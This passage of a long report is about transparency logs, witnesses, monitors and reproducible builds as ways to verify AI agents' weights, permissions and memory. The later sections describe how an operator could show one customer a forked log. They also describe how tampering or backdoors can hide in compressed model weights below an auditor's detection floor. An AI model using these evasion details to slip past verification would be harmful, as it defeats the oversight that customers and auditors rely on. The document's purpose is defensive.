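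Gossip was never widely adopted. Meiklejohn and colleagues quote an earlier finding of "next to no deployment in the wild" and blame designs that needed big changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many participants, or a blockchain. *CTng*, a 2026 conference paper by Kong, James and colleagues, reports that nobody has standardised or deployed gossip for certificate logs since. The browser designs needed cooperation from browser makers, website owners and auditors, and a browser that adopted one early would have had few partners to exchange information with.

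Meiklejohn and colleagues tried to make gossip easier to deploy by having a small group of witnesses do it. The log sends each new tree head to all the witnesses, and each witness stores it after checking that it extends the last one that witness accepted. A client then asks the witnesses for their recent tree heads and accepts the newest one that enough of them have signed. In simulations with a 100-millisecond delay on every message, a tree head took between 0.3 and 3.1 seconds to reach enough witnesses. The slowest case had few witnesses, each online only 90% of the time, so the log had to keep retrying. The client's check took about 0.2 seconds and used between 17 and 145 kilobytes of data. The client also loses some privacy, because every witness it contacts learns which logs it follows.

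### What a witness signs

In newer systems, the log collects the witnesses' signatures and attaches them to the tree head, so the client doesn't have to contact anyone. This idea goes back to Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. They wanted to protect people whose internet connection is controlled by the attacker, such as customers of a provider under an authoritarian government. Gossip can't help them, because the attacker can block every message that would expose the split, but they can still count signatures on their own devices.

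A witness stores only one tree head for each log it follows. To get a signature, the log sends the witness its new tree head and a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof, replaces the stored tree head and signs the new one. This signature, called a cosignature, means that the tree was the largest the witness had seen for that log at a given time. It doesn't mean that the entries are true, or even that the witness read them.

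Niels Möller pointed out on the mailing list of Sigsum, a log for signatures, that a single cosignature proves nothing about the log's earlier behavior, because it could be the first that the witness ever gave. Two cosignatures from the same witness prove that every entry in the smaller tree is still in the larger one. A cosignature is useful to the customer mainly because the witness, having cosigned a tree that includes her entry 8, will refuse to cosign any later tree without it.

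This protects her only if the people who look for suspicious entries rely on some of the same witnesses. If she trusts witnesses 1 to 5 and the auditor trusts witnesses 6 to 10, the operator can show X3 to the first group and W3 to the second without any witness noticing, even though all ten are honest. Niels Möller also suggested making the log commit to a tree head before the operator can tell which witness is asking, so that the operator can't easily show each group a different history.

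Witnesses also have to guard against a simpler trick. The operator could put X3 into the only version of the log, get it cosigned, and keep showing the auditor the tree head from 9 March. The two tree heads are consistent, but the auditor never sees entry 8. Each cosignature includes the time, so the auditor can refuse a tree head whose cosignatures are more than, say, a day old. This check is easy to forget. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda says he first left it out of a small public log he built as a demonstration, then added it later in 15 lines of code.

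### How many signatures are enough

The customer's software contains a list of n witnesses and accepts a tree head only if at least k of them have signed it. The right value of k depends on f, the number of witnesses who might help the operator cheat.

An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting tree heads, while a dishonest one may sign both. Counting the signatures on both tree heads together gives:

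```
from honest witnesses:      at most n − f
from dishonest witnesses:   at most 2f
total:                      at most n + f
```

The operator needs k signatures on each tree head, or 2k in all. It can't get them if 2k is greater than n + f, so the customer is safe when:

```
2k − n > f
```

Take a rule of 5 out of 8. Here 2k − n is 2, so the rule withstands one dishonest witness but not two. With two, the operator can divide the six honest witnesses equally:

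```
tree head with W3:   honest 1, 2, 3   dishonest 7, 8   5 signatures
tree head with X3:   honest 4, 5, 6   dishonest 7, 8   5 signatures
```

This majority rule fails even though three quarters of the witnesses are honest. If the rule instead requires 7 out of 10 witnesses, 2k − n is 4, so it withstands three dishonest witnesses.

Requiring more signatures makes the log easier to block. If fewer than k witnesses respond, the log can't publish a tree head that customers will accept. The table shows both limits:

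| Rule | Dishonest witnesses it withstands | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 of 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 of 10 | 9 | 0 |

Each extra signature required lets the rule withstand two more dishonest witnesses but one fewer absent witness. Dishonest witnesses can also choose to stay silent, so the number of signatures required, k, should be no larger than the number of honest witnesses, n − f. Möller combined the two limits and found that k must be more than two thirds of n. The smallest suitable values of k for one to ten witnesses are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7. A log therefore needs at least four witnesses to keep working after losing one.

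Under the 7-of-10 rule, if three witnesses refuse to sign, the other seven must all be online whenever the log publishes. Meiklejohn and colleagues reach the same result and call perfect uptime unrealistic. It seems more practical to assume that only one of the ten is dishonest, which lets up to two of the others be offline at once.

Customers can require fewer witness signatures if monitors, the parties who read the log's entries, require more. In Valsorda's example, clients require signatures from 3 of 10 witnesses, and the log must regularly show monitors signatures from at least 8. The two groups of signers must share at least 3 + 8 − 10 = 1 witness, so this works only if that witness is honest. To withstand two dishonest witnesses, monitors would need all 10 signatures. This arrangement suits an agent log quite well, since a customer's phone may need an answer at once, while a monitor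 can wait a few hours for the slower witnesses.

The operator's own witness should count as dishonest in these calculations. Valsorda's demonstration, a server for looking up people's encryption keys, requires signatures from 2 of 3 witnesses. One belongs to Google, one to the privacy company Mullvad, and one to Valsorda's own organisation, Geomys, which also runs the server. Geomys could cheat by showing one tree head to Google and a conflicting one to Mullvad, then signing both itself. Each version would have two signatures, without Google or Mullvad having to collude. Replacing Geomys with an outside witness, or requiring all three signatures, would fix this.

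Software that requires evidence from several logs or witnesses must also count each one only once. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834*, a notice from Croatia's computer emergency team, describes a flaw in one of Sigstore's programs for checking signatures. Users could require evidence from several logs, but the program counted entries instead of logs, so one compromised log could satisfy the rule. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw. If software made the same mistake with witnesses, a single compromised witness could satisfy a rule that requires 7 of 10.

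Ten witnesses could be enough for an agent log, each adding an ordinary 64-byte signature. A log with thousands of witnesses could use the method of Syta and colleagues, which combines all the signatures into one of about 100 bytes. In their tests, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. A group of more than 3,000 witnesses could withstand 1,000 conspirators. Finding that many independent organisations would be much harder than combining their signatures.

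### Witnesses in 2026

Sigsum relies most heavily on witnesses. The Sigsum poster assumes that an attacker controls the signer's key, the log and a few of the witnesses. Sigsum's *Getting started* describes a test in which the user submits a file's digest and waits about ten seconds for a proof that satisfies a named list of witnesses. She can then check the proof offline, and the check fails if she deletes the cosignature. A customer of agent A would also want a client that rejects proofs without the required cosignatures, because the operator could easily bypass the witnesses if cosignatures were optional.

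Sigstore, the service that many model developers would use, is further behind. Its *Rekor v2 GA* announced a new version of its log in October 2025 and promised built-in witnessing "soon", and the release notes show that an update on 10 November enabled it. Sigstore planned to move everyone to the new version, but in 2026 it decided to keep the old one, Rekor v1, as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future. One reason was that the coming switch to quantum-resistant cryptography will force users to update their software anyway. Signers can opt in to v2, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that uses it by default. Anyone who signs a model with Sigstore's default settings still gets an entry in v1, which has no built-in witnessing.

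The Go checksum database is a Google log that records the digest of every published version of packages in the Go programming language. Go's tools keep the latest tree head they have seen, and Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* lets users upload it with a single command and check it against the auditor's own copy of the log. In February 2026 that copy covered about 50 million entries, all verified. This kind of gossip was never widely adopted for browsers, but it is practical here because programmers can run a command and the tree head reveals little about them. However, it protects only those who think to use it, and someone who has been shown a false history has no particular reason to check.

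Most public witnesses are not yet ready for an agent log to depend on. The Witness Network, a shared project, keeps lists of logs that its members automatically follow, so a new log can get witnesses by asking to join a list. In April 2026, Google offered witnesses for development and staging and was still preparing one for production. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs" and says that an outage won't page anybody. IPng Networks, a small network company, promises to support its testing witness until December 2029. An operator that wanted a 7-of-10 rule today would have to rely partly on services like these, or pay for better ones.

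According to Kong and colleagues, nothing in the current system for web certificate logs, the oldest and largest logs, checks whether a log shows everyone the same tree. Chrome's two-log rule means that an attacker who wants to hide a certificate has to corrupt both logs. Chrome also checks a small sample of the logs' promises to include certificates. If an agent's operator runs its only log, the operator can show people different histories without having to corrupt a second log.

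Kong and colleagues propose that the organisations that read certificate logs compare tree heads among themselves and jointly sign the result. A browser could then get everything it needs from any one of them. Their prototype handled more than the world's current volume of new certificates with 32 organisations, up to 8 of them faulty. Because the organisations communicate with each other, the design needs only a majority of them to be honest, whereas witnesses who work separately need an honest two thirds if the log is also to stay available.

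### Google's claim about signed models

A public log, like any other log, can show different histories to different people, which is called a split view. In April 2025, Google wrote that recording model signatures in a public log ensures that "split-view attacks are not possible", so that every user would get exactly the same model. The claim about split views was too strong, and Sigstore's log had no witnesses built in at the time. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, on the site where Google's log engineers publish, says that such logs deserve their reputation only if they provide a globally consistent list.

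Google's statement is easier to defend if the model's developer is the only suspect, because Sigstore runs the log. A developer who signed a special model for one customer would need Sigstore's help, or a stolen copy of its key, to hide that model's log entry from everyone else. An agent operator that ran its own log could hide an entry by itself.

Even an honest log doesn't guarantee that every customer gets the same model. A developer can sign two different models under the same name and log both signatures. Different customers could then receive different models, each with a valid proof. Witnesses, or readers who compare tree heads, ensure that everyone sees the same list of signatures, but someone still has to notice that the list contains two models under one name.

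### When only one customer is looking

A popular website's certificate reaches millions of browsers, so a log operator who wanted to hide a false one would have to deceive many people or choose carefully whom to deceive. But many entries about an agent concern only one customer. If the operator forks the log for that customer, she may be the only person with the false tree head, and the fork can then be detected only by comparing her tree head with someone else's.

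A customer is better off if all customers share one log. A tree head covers every entry, so she can compare hers with any other customer's, even if that customer uses a different agent. The tree head also covers the map roots for everyone's memory, if the operator puts them in the same log. If each customer had a separate log, she would have nobody to compare tree heads with. Witnesses could follow the separate logs, but probably not a million of them. Judging by its name, one of the lists that Google's staging witness uses appears to be limited to 4,000 logs and ten requests a second.

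The agent can't reliably do the comparison for her because it runs on the operator's servers. The operator can block its messages to an auditor, or change its software so that it always reports a match. Her phone should do the comparison instead, over a connection the operator doesn't control. Dahlberg and colleagues concede that no method of comparing tree heads after the fact protects a client whom an attacker has cut off completely. Cosignatures would still protect her in that case, as long as her phone already has the witnesses' public keys.

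Customers would most likely get the list of witness keys from the operator's own app. The operator could fill the list with ten witnesses that it secretly runs, or send one customer an update with a different list. Browser makers solve a similar problem by giving all their users the same list of trusted certificate logs. An agent's customers would need a list from someone other than the operator, such as a phone maker or a consumer group. Meiklejohn and colleagues left open how to change the set of witnesses safely once clients are using it. This matters because a customer with last year's list and an auditor with this year's might share too few witnesses.

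Agents that deal with each other have the same problem on a smaller scale. Tulpa's *Witness Service* describes a protocol in which each agent keeps its own hash chain of events. A malicious agent could keep two chains and show each partner a different one, so a witness service records the events of both sides. The only such service is at the project's own web address. With n and k both equal to 1, the protocol can't withstand a dishonest witness, and it has no backup when the service is offline.

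Enough independent witnesses can prevent agent A's operator from giving the customer a private version of entry 8. The operator can still load X3 for her and record this in the shared log as an entry that applies only to her account. All ten witnesses would sign the resulting tree head, because they check only that the log has grown without changes to earlier entries.

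## Who reads the log, and what an entry lets them judge

If agent A's operator records in the shared log that one customer's agent runs weights X3, the entry helps that customer only if somebody reads it and sees that something is wrong. Standard software can check the log itself, whatever its entries are about, but judging the entries takes a reader who understands them. According to transparency.dev, the right reader varies from log to log. Anyone can search Google's Go database for a package version with two different digests, but only a website's owner can recognise a certificate she never requested, because nobody else knows what she requested.

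### Claims and the people who can check them

Google's log engineers use the *Claimant Model*, described in the documentation for their Trillian log software, to work out who can judge an entry. It defines four roles. A claimant signs a claim. A believer acts on the claim, and would not have done so if it were false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true, and reports false claims to an arbiter, who can do something about them. With a web certificate, the claimant is the certificate authority, which claims that the site's owner authorised it to issue the certificate. The browser is the believer, the site's owner is the verifier, and the browser's maker is the arbiter, because it can stop trusting the authority. The log is meant to let the site's owner find every certificate that browsers might have relied on.

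The claim must be falsifiable, such as "agent A now runs weights that passed the tests in report R3" rather than "agent A now runs better weights". If a claim has several parts, each part needs a verifier. In the phone update example from Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model*, the manufacturer's security team can check that the digest matches its own release list and that the version number is new, while a separate security company looks for malware.

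Entries about agents also combine several claims:

| Entry | Claim | Who relies on it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 12 March | Report R3 is about the file with digest W3 | Customers | Anyone who can read the report |
| | W3 passed the tests in R3 | Customers | Someone who has the weights and can rerun the tests |
| | Two employees approved the change | Customers | Anyone can check the signatures, but only the employees know whether they made them |
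| Permission, 14 March | The customer approved payments at 10:04 | Payment service | The customer |
| | The permission expired at 10:15 | The customer | Payment service |
| Memory, 21 March | Version 1 contains the notes her phone received | The customer, and later her bank | Her phone |
| | She likes fast checkout | The agent | The customer |

Nobody can check from the log alone that agent A runs W3, so the table leaves that claim out. Much of the remaining checking depends on the customer, who has limited time for it.

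### Why a monitor reads everything

A monitor checks the log for changes that should not have happened. It has to download every entry, because the log's server could leave some out of search results without being detected. The Go database has an open-source monitor that does this, and transparency.dev offers it as a template for other logs. The program copies the whole log, checks the copy against the signed tree head, searches it for duplicate versions, and then keeps checking for new entries. A monitor for agents could reuse most of that code and replace the duplicate search with its own rules.

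A verifiable map would spare the customer this work for entries under her own label. She would still need everyone else's entries to check whether her agent differs from theirs. She could have a monitoring service read the log for her, but then she would have to trust it to pass on everything relevant. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) describes an extension that lets website owners verify the notifications they get from such a service.

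A monitor also needs the log's server to send entries fast enough for it to keep up. Le Bihan (2025), in *Rate Limiting Issues with DigiCert CT Logs*, found that DigiCert's limit on requests barely matched the growth of its log, so a monitor that fell behind could never catch up. An operator that ran its own log could use a similar limit to slow down an unwelcome reader.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

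The internet company Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Someone with a certificate and its private key could have impersonated the service if they could also intercept traffic from a device that trusted Fina. Fina was on Microsoft's list of trusted authorities, but not on those of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple or Android. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests and entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone misused them.

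Fina had put the certificates in public logs, where anyone could find them. The first certificate dates from 18 February 2024, but Cloudflare's timeline shows no sign that anybody noticed until a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months later. Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for reporting security flaws and misjudged both. It began to investigate on 3 September, after a report on a public mailing list.

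Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates certificate logs and runs a monitor that warns its customers about this kind of mistake. It writes that "we failed three times". First, its monitor could not raise alerts about certificates for numeric addresses. Second, even if it had raised them, the company had too many names and certificates for staff to review every alert by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Third, because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its own domains.

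Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within 33 minutes of issuing them. Someone who checked once a day for currently valid certificates could easily have missed all five. A monitor of agents could just as easily miss a permission that lasts from 10:04 to 10:15, so it has to read the history as well as the current state.

Finding the certificates also took some luck. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that look up addresses through 1.1.1.1 do not, so Fina could have kept these out of the logs and they would still have worked in those programs. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, listed three certificates for 1.1.1.1 that were still valid on 3 September. By the next day, others had also found one for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle, and several for private addresses and malformed names.

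### How much monitoring services miss

Most website owners who want monitoring use an outside service. *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared five such services in 2018, using 6,000 websites. None of the five returned every certificate for every site.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, tested six certificate search services for 52 days in early 2020. They pooled the results for about 4,000 websites, a total of 964,050 certificates, and counted how many each service had at some point failed to return when it should have. The share ranged from 8.4% for crt.sh, a free search site run by the certificate authority Sectigo, to 65.7% for Facebook's service. These figures include certificates that turned up late. Crt.sh and a service from SSLMate eventually returned every certificate, but more than half never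 appeared in Entrust's results. Entrust cut off each search at 5,000 results, and Facebook's service lost certificates between pages of results.

SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, disputes the 2021 paper. When Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked about it on a mailing list, Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first of several pages of results. He also said they had never been able to name a valid certificate that the service had missed. The later finding that SSLMate's service permanently missed no certificates is consistent with his account. The case against Facebook's and Entrust's services is stronger, because Sun and colleagues traced most of the gaps to specific faults, and Facebook fixed its paging fault after they reported it.

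An attacker who knows about such a fault can use it to hide an entry. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would not have appeared in a search for "www.facebook.com", though browsers treat the two as the same site. In an agent's log, a monitor searching for "agent A" could miss an entry that has an extra space after the name. The log should reject any name that isn't in a standard form.

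Search services also fall behind. Goessens (2024) noticed in *Backlog on monitored logs ?* that some certificates took a week or more to appear on crt.sh. Sectigo confirmed that performance problems had begun on 30 October. The site still had 760 million entries to process in January 2025 and only caught up around the end of April. Fina issued two of its certificates for 1.1.1.1 during those months. Users in *Crt.sh not updating* reported that the site was weeks behind again in May 2026.

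A monitor of agents should publish how much of the log it has processed, so that customers can tell whether it found no suspicious entries or has fallen behind in reading them. It also makes sense to compare monitors. Sun and colleagues propose "watchers" that send the same search to several monitoring services and investigate when the answers differ.

### Rules a program can apply

Some changes to an agent look suspicious whatever they do, and a program can spot them without access to the weights. Suppose agent A's operator has promised to test all new weights, to change weights only on the 1st and 15th of each month, and to get two people's approval before widening a permission. A monitor could then raise an alarm in four situations:

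- New weights have no evaluation report, or the report doesn't contain their digest.
- The operator changes weights on any other day.
- A new permission state allows something the previous one didn't, and fewer than two approvers signed it.
- One customer's agent gets different weights from the rest.

In May the log gains five entries:

| Entry | Date | Applies to | Change | Report | Approvers | Alarm |
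|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 May | Everyone | Weights W5 to W6 | R6 | 2 | None |
| 32 | 4 May | Everyone | May also delete mail | Not required | 1 | Second approver missing |
| 33 | 15 May | Everyone | Weights W6 to W7 | None | 2 | No report |
| 34 | 19 May | Everyone | Weights W7 to W6 | R6 | 2 | Wrong day |
| 35 | 23 May | One customer | Weights W6 to X6 | R6 | 2 | Report is for other weights; wrong day; one customer differs |

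The monitor has to open the reports to judge entry 35 correctly. The entry's report field is filled in, but R6 contains the digest W6, so nobody has shown that X6 passed any tests.

Entry 34 is probably harmless. The operator seems to have released W7 without testing it, found a problem four days later and gone back to W6, which is what customers would want. Even entry 35 could be innocent, because companies often try a new version on a few customers first, and some business customers order their own model. If the monitor raised an alarm about every trial, its readers would probably start to ignore it. The operator could prevent most of these false alarms by logging each trial in advance, with its size and end date. It could also label emergency returns to an earlier version, and the monitor could confirm each return by finding the old digest in the log.

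The rules are only as good as the promises behind them. If the operator never announces a schedule, no update can break it.

### What a digest can't show

Entry 31 raised no alarm, but W6 could still contain a backdoor, because a digest shows that the weights changed but doesn't show what the new weights do. The same is true of a prompt if the log contains only its digest, although an operator can publish a prompt much more easily than weights.

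One remedy is to give accredited auditors access to the weights. An auditor would receive the files for W5 and W6, recompute both digests and check them against the log, and run tests that the operator hasn't seen. The auditor would then add a signed statement to the log with the two digests and the test results. Customers could set their software to reject weights without such a statement.

This brings back some of the trust that the log was meant to remove. Customers would have to believe that the auditor is competent, independent of the operator and careful with secret weights. Even a good auditor can miss a backdoor that responds only to one unusual phrase. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) traces a similar pattern in the certificate system, where each new piece of infrastructure moves trust from old roles to new ones. That can still be an improvement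 if the new roles are spread over more parties, or if the parties who hold them have better reasons to be honest.

Auditors also overlook whatever falls outside their usual scope. In Fina's incident report, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic explains that the company's regular internal audits concentrated on customers' certificates and paid too little attention to test certificates, which Fina's published rules had allowed since June 2019. The Croatian supervisor later told Fina to get an outside assessment as soon as possible. An auditor of agents would also need access to trial versions and internal deployments, since an operator might not think of those as releases.

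A signed statement in a public log at least makes auditors easier to hold accountable. If W6 turns out to have an obvious fault, anyone can see who approved it. A regulator could also test the auditors by sending several of them the same model with a planted backdoor and comparing their reports.

### Who would pay

Companies fund much of the monitoring of web certificates and offer some of it for free. Sectigo runs crt.sh at no charge, and Cloudflare's staff relied on it during the Fina investigation. But Sectigo's *Revamping crt.sh* (2026) says that the company maintains the site on a "best-effort basis", that its servers are constantly overloaded, and that copies of its 68-terabyte database freeze almost daily. Let's Encrypt's *Monitoring Service Options*, updated in July 2026, recommends a commercial service that monitors up to 250 certificates for free, but doesn't guarantee the reliability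 of any service on its list. In the discussion that Kimura started, Matt Palmer argued that people who need complete results should get a contract that promises them, and otherwise have no grounds to complain.

For agents, the effort of checking a claim depends on who can check it. The four rules above work the same way for all customers, so one honest and well-funded monitor could apply them for everybody. A large business customer, an insurer or a consumer group might pay for that. If the operator paid, it could choose a monitor that rarely complained. But a monitor can't know whether a particular customer likes fast checkout, so her phone has to show her such changes and ask about them. This takes her attention, and she will probably stop reading if the phone asks after every conversation.

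### After an alarm

Fina's certificates stopped being dangerous soon after people who could act learned about them. Cloudflare declared an incident 69 minutes after the report on the mailing list. About nine hours later, Microsoft told Cloudflare that it was blocking the certificates, and Fina had revoked all of them by the next morning. Microsoft could block them because Windows trusted Fina and Microsoft controlled the list of certificate authorities that Windows trusts. Mozilla had never trusted Fina, so its representative could only encourage Fina to publish an incident report, which it did.

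No company has comparable power over an agent's operator. The mail provider comes closest, because it can suspend agent A's access to customers' mailboxes until the operator explains entry 35. A payment service could do the same. A phone maker could remove the operator's app, and a regulator could order the operator to stop, though probably not within hours. Treitz leaves the response to detection outside the certificate protocol, and an agent's log would likewise need a separate agreement on who receives alarms, how soon the operator must answer, and who may suspend what in the meantime. The operator should also record its answer in the log, so that it can't give the customer one explanation and the regulator another.

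A suspension does harm if the alarm is false. Cutting agent A off from every mailbox on 19 May would have punished the operator for withdrawing a faulty model. For the riskiest changes, it may be better to let the monitor finish before the change takes effect. Trillian distinguishes believers who act on a claim at once from those who wait until somebody has verified it, and suggests choosing according to what is at stake. The customer's calendar could accept new weights immediately, while her payment service waited a day for the monitor's result. The payment service would have refused payments from X6 on 23 May, before the agent had spent anything.

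## Reproducible builds for agent software and model files

Suppose agent A's operator publishes the source code of the wrapper program around its model. The log contains T5, the digest of the compiled program. An auditor reads all the code and finds nothing wrong, but he still can't tell whether the logged program came from that code. The operator could have added a backdoor just before compiling. The auditor could compile the code himself, but if honest builds of the same code give different digests, a mismatch wouldn't be evidence of tampering.

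Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, gives the usual definition of a reproducible build, which is that anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the same files, bit for bit. A mismatch therefore shows that the logged program was not produced from the source, environment and instructions the auditor used. If the auditor's copy has the digest T5, nobody inserted anything between the published source and the logged program. Levsen points out that the source itself may still be insecure.

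Some parts of an agent, such as prompts and Python scripts, need no build, so the logged file is the text the auditor reads. Compiled programs and compressed weights are harder to audit because they have to be built from other files.

### Rebuilding an operating system

Debian (2026), a free operating system with tens of thousands of packages, announced in May that it must ship reproducible packages. Most failures to reproduce a build have mundane causes. Many programs store the build time or the name of the build folder, so two builds differ even when nobody has tampered with either. Developers remove such details where they can. For the rest, Debian publishes a file with each package that records the compiler, libraries and other conditions of the original build.

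Separate computers called rebuilders then recreate the recorded conditions, compile the source again and compare the output with the file Debian distributes. Debian had five or six rebuilders in May. Levsen, who works on the main one, asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him, and encouraged them to set up more. The developers hope to use transparency logs later to share and compare the rebuilders' results.

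On 9 May 2026, the main rebuilder could recreate 97.2% of packages for ordinary Intel and AMD processors in forky, the next version of Debian, and 98.3% of packages that run on any processor. The Reproducible Builds project runs a tougher test that varies the build environment, and 95.4% of forky's packages pass it. An agent's auditor needs only the easier test, because the goal is to recreate one program under the conditions its operator recorded.

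Debian now blocks new packages that fail the reproducibility test, and new versions that fail when earlier ones passed, though developers can ask for exceptions. A similar rule for an agent's log could exclude any program that no rebuilder has reproduced. The rule would need exceptions for emergencies. Only 82.7% of security updates for Debian's current release were reproducible on the same processors, though the group was small, with 15 failures.

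A log can include the information any reader needs to repeat a build. transparency.dev describes such a log for the firmware of the USB armory, a tiny computer. Each entry identifies the source version, the build tools and the digest of the result. Agent A's operator could log the same three things, but if it kept the source secret, only auditors with access to the code could check them.

### Recreating compressed models

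The operator's servers may run Q3, a compressed copy of the weights W3, so an auditor would like to repeat the compression and compare digests. Liu and Tsai measured how often outsiders could do this for downloadable models. They studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. In August 2026 they selected the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, two of which contained no GGUF weights.

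None of the other 198 repositories recorded enough for an outsider to recreate a compressed file bit for bit. By the looser of two counting rules, 148 had obtainable original weights and calibration data. But none fully recorded the build environment, and GGUF has no field for it. Nineteen listed the llama.cpp version on their public description page, and none listed the compiler, processor type or rounding setting.

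A missing record doesn't make a file impossible to recreate. Liu and Tsai tried with eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. The publisher of all eight discloses more than most. From the description pages alone, they could recreate only one file. Two settings were missing:

- **The recipe.** A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests one standard method, but the publisher had stored some parts of the newer models at higher precision than that method would.
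- **Floating-point contraction.** This compiler setting determines whether the program rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

Once they supplied both, seven of the eight files matched on an x86 computer (Intel or AMD), and five matched on an arm64 Apple computer. The file that failed on both came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapted itself to the processor it was compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the publisher's. In the other two files that failed on arm64, one part of the model contained blocks of zeros that the two processors stored as different bytes, so the digests differed even though the numbers were equal.

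Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration statistics from the same text, and none of the 186 sets of values matched the originals exactly. The values typically differed by about 0.006%, but this changed 141 of the model's 335 parts after compression. The operator therefore has to keep the calibration file as well as record its digest in the log.

### Why honest computers disagree

The order of additions can change a model's weights because of rounding, as it can when an auditor merges updates. Take a floating-point format, the usual kind for a model's numbers, that keeps three digits:

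```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain that a graphics processor (GPU) may split a long sum among thousands of parallel units, while an ordinary processor adds the numbers in order. Their results can differ in the last digits even when both work correctly.

Contraction has a similar effect. Take 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60, where the exact product is 5.6088:

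```
rounding after each step:   5.61 − 5.60    =  0.01
rounding once at the end:   5.6088 − 5.60  =  0.0088
```

Such a small difference can alter many stored weights. In the 4-bit formats, a block of weights shares a scale, and each weight is roughly that scale times a small whole number. The compression program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. Suppose the calculation above gives the error for one scale, and a second scale has an error of 0.009. A program that rounds twice gets 0.01 for the first scale and keeps the second, while a program that rounds once gets 0.0088 and keeps the first. The two programs then store different whole numbers for the block.

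Liu and Tsai got identical output every time they repeated a compression with the same program on the same machine. Default builds on their Apple computer and their x86 computer produced different files in three of four formats. Turning contraction off made the files from the two computers identical in all four. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, from 10.744 to 10.750. That increase is too small to distinguish from chance, though they measured it on only one model and one collection of text. As of September 2026, llama.cpp still did not turn contraction off by default.

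### What can hide in a small difference

An auditor who can't get an exact match might accept a near one. Someone could then hide tampering among the ordinary rounding differences, so Liu and Tsai compared the two in a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights. Rebuilding the model without tampering changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by about 1% of a standard deviation, while changing a stored whole number by one step typically moved the weight by 27%. An auditor can look for tampering by counting the weights that moved by more than, say, 10%.

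This count has a detection floor, the smallest amount of tampering it reliably finds. The floor was 0.02% of the weights in each part of the model when the auditor knew which two build environments he was comparing, and about 0.2% when he had to allow for all five pairs of environments used to set the threshold. At the higher floor, about two million altered weights could go undetected, and allowing for more environments would increase that number.

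Those floors apply to changes scattered at random in one family of models. An attacker who chooses which weights to change can do better. Liu and Tsai could hide 4.7 million changes by altering only weights whose steps were unusually small, although these changes had little combined effect. They also made small changes to the numbers that represent a single word, after which the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests detected this. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

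Comparing digests would have exposed all of these changes. Checking a random sample of the file is weaker. If an attacker has altered m of a model's N blocks, an auditor who recreates k of them finds at least one altered block with a probability of about:

```
1 − e^(−km/N)
```

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 are bad, an auditor needs to check roughly 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file, for a 95% chance of finding one. If only one is bad, the auditor needs to check 95% of the file for the same chance.

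Even an exact match shows only that the operator compressed the weights honestly. Researchers have built models that misbehave only after someone compresses them. If W3 were such a model, the auditor would recreate the same harmful file. He would also have to check how W3 was trained.

### Getting the same answer twice

Much of today's training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. To repeat such training exactly, an auditor has to reproduce the answers too, or get a saved copy of them.

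Models often give different answers to the same question because the software picks each word partly at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that turning this randomness off isn't enough to make the answers identical. According to the lab's explanation, as summarised in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a server handles several requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The lab wrote replacement software that gave identical output in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later cut this loss to about 34%.

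An auditor who can copy the operator's setup may need fewer resources to repeat a computation exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the GPU model, software, compression format and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. Some models compressed to whole numbers were exceptions.

Other researchers are trying to remove the need for matching equipment. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to get the same output when the number of GPUs sharing the model changes. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes doing the calculations with whole numbers, which give the same sum in whatever order they are added. A small Qwen model produced the same digest on an Apple processor and an AMD one, and a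 larger model gave the same result on six machines as on one.

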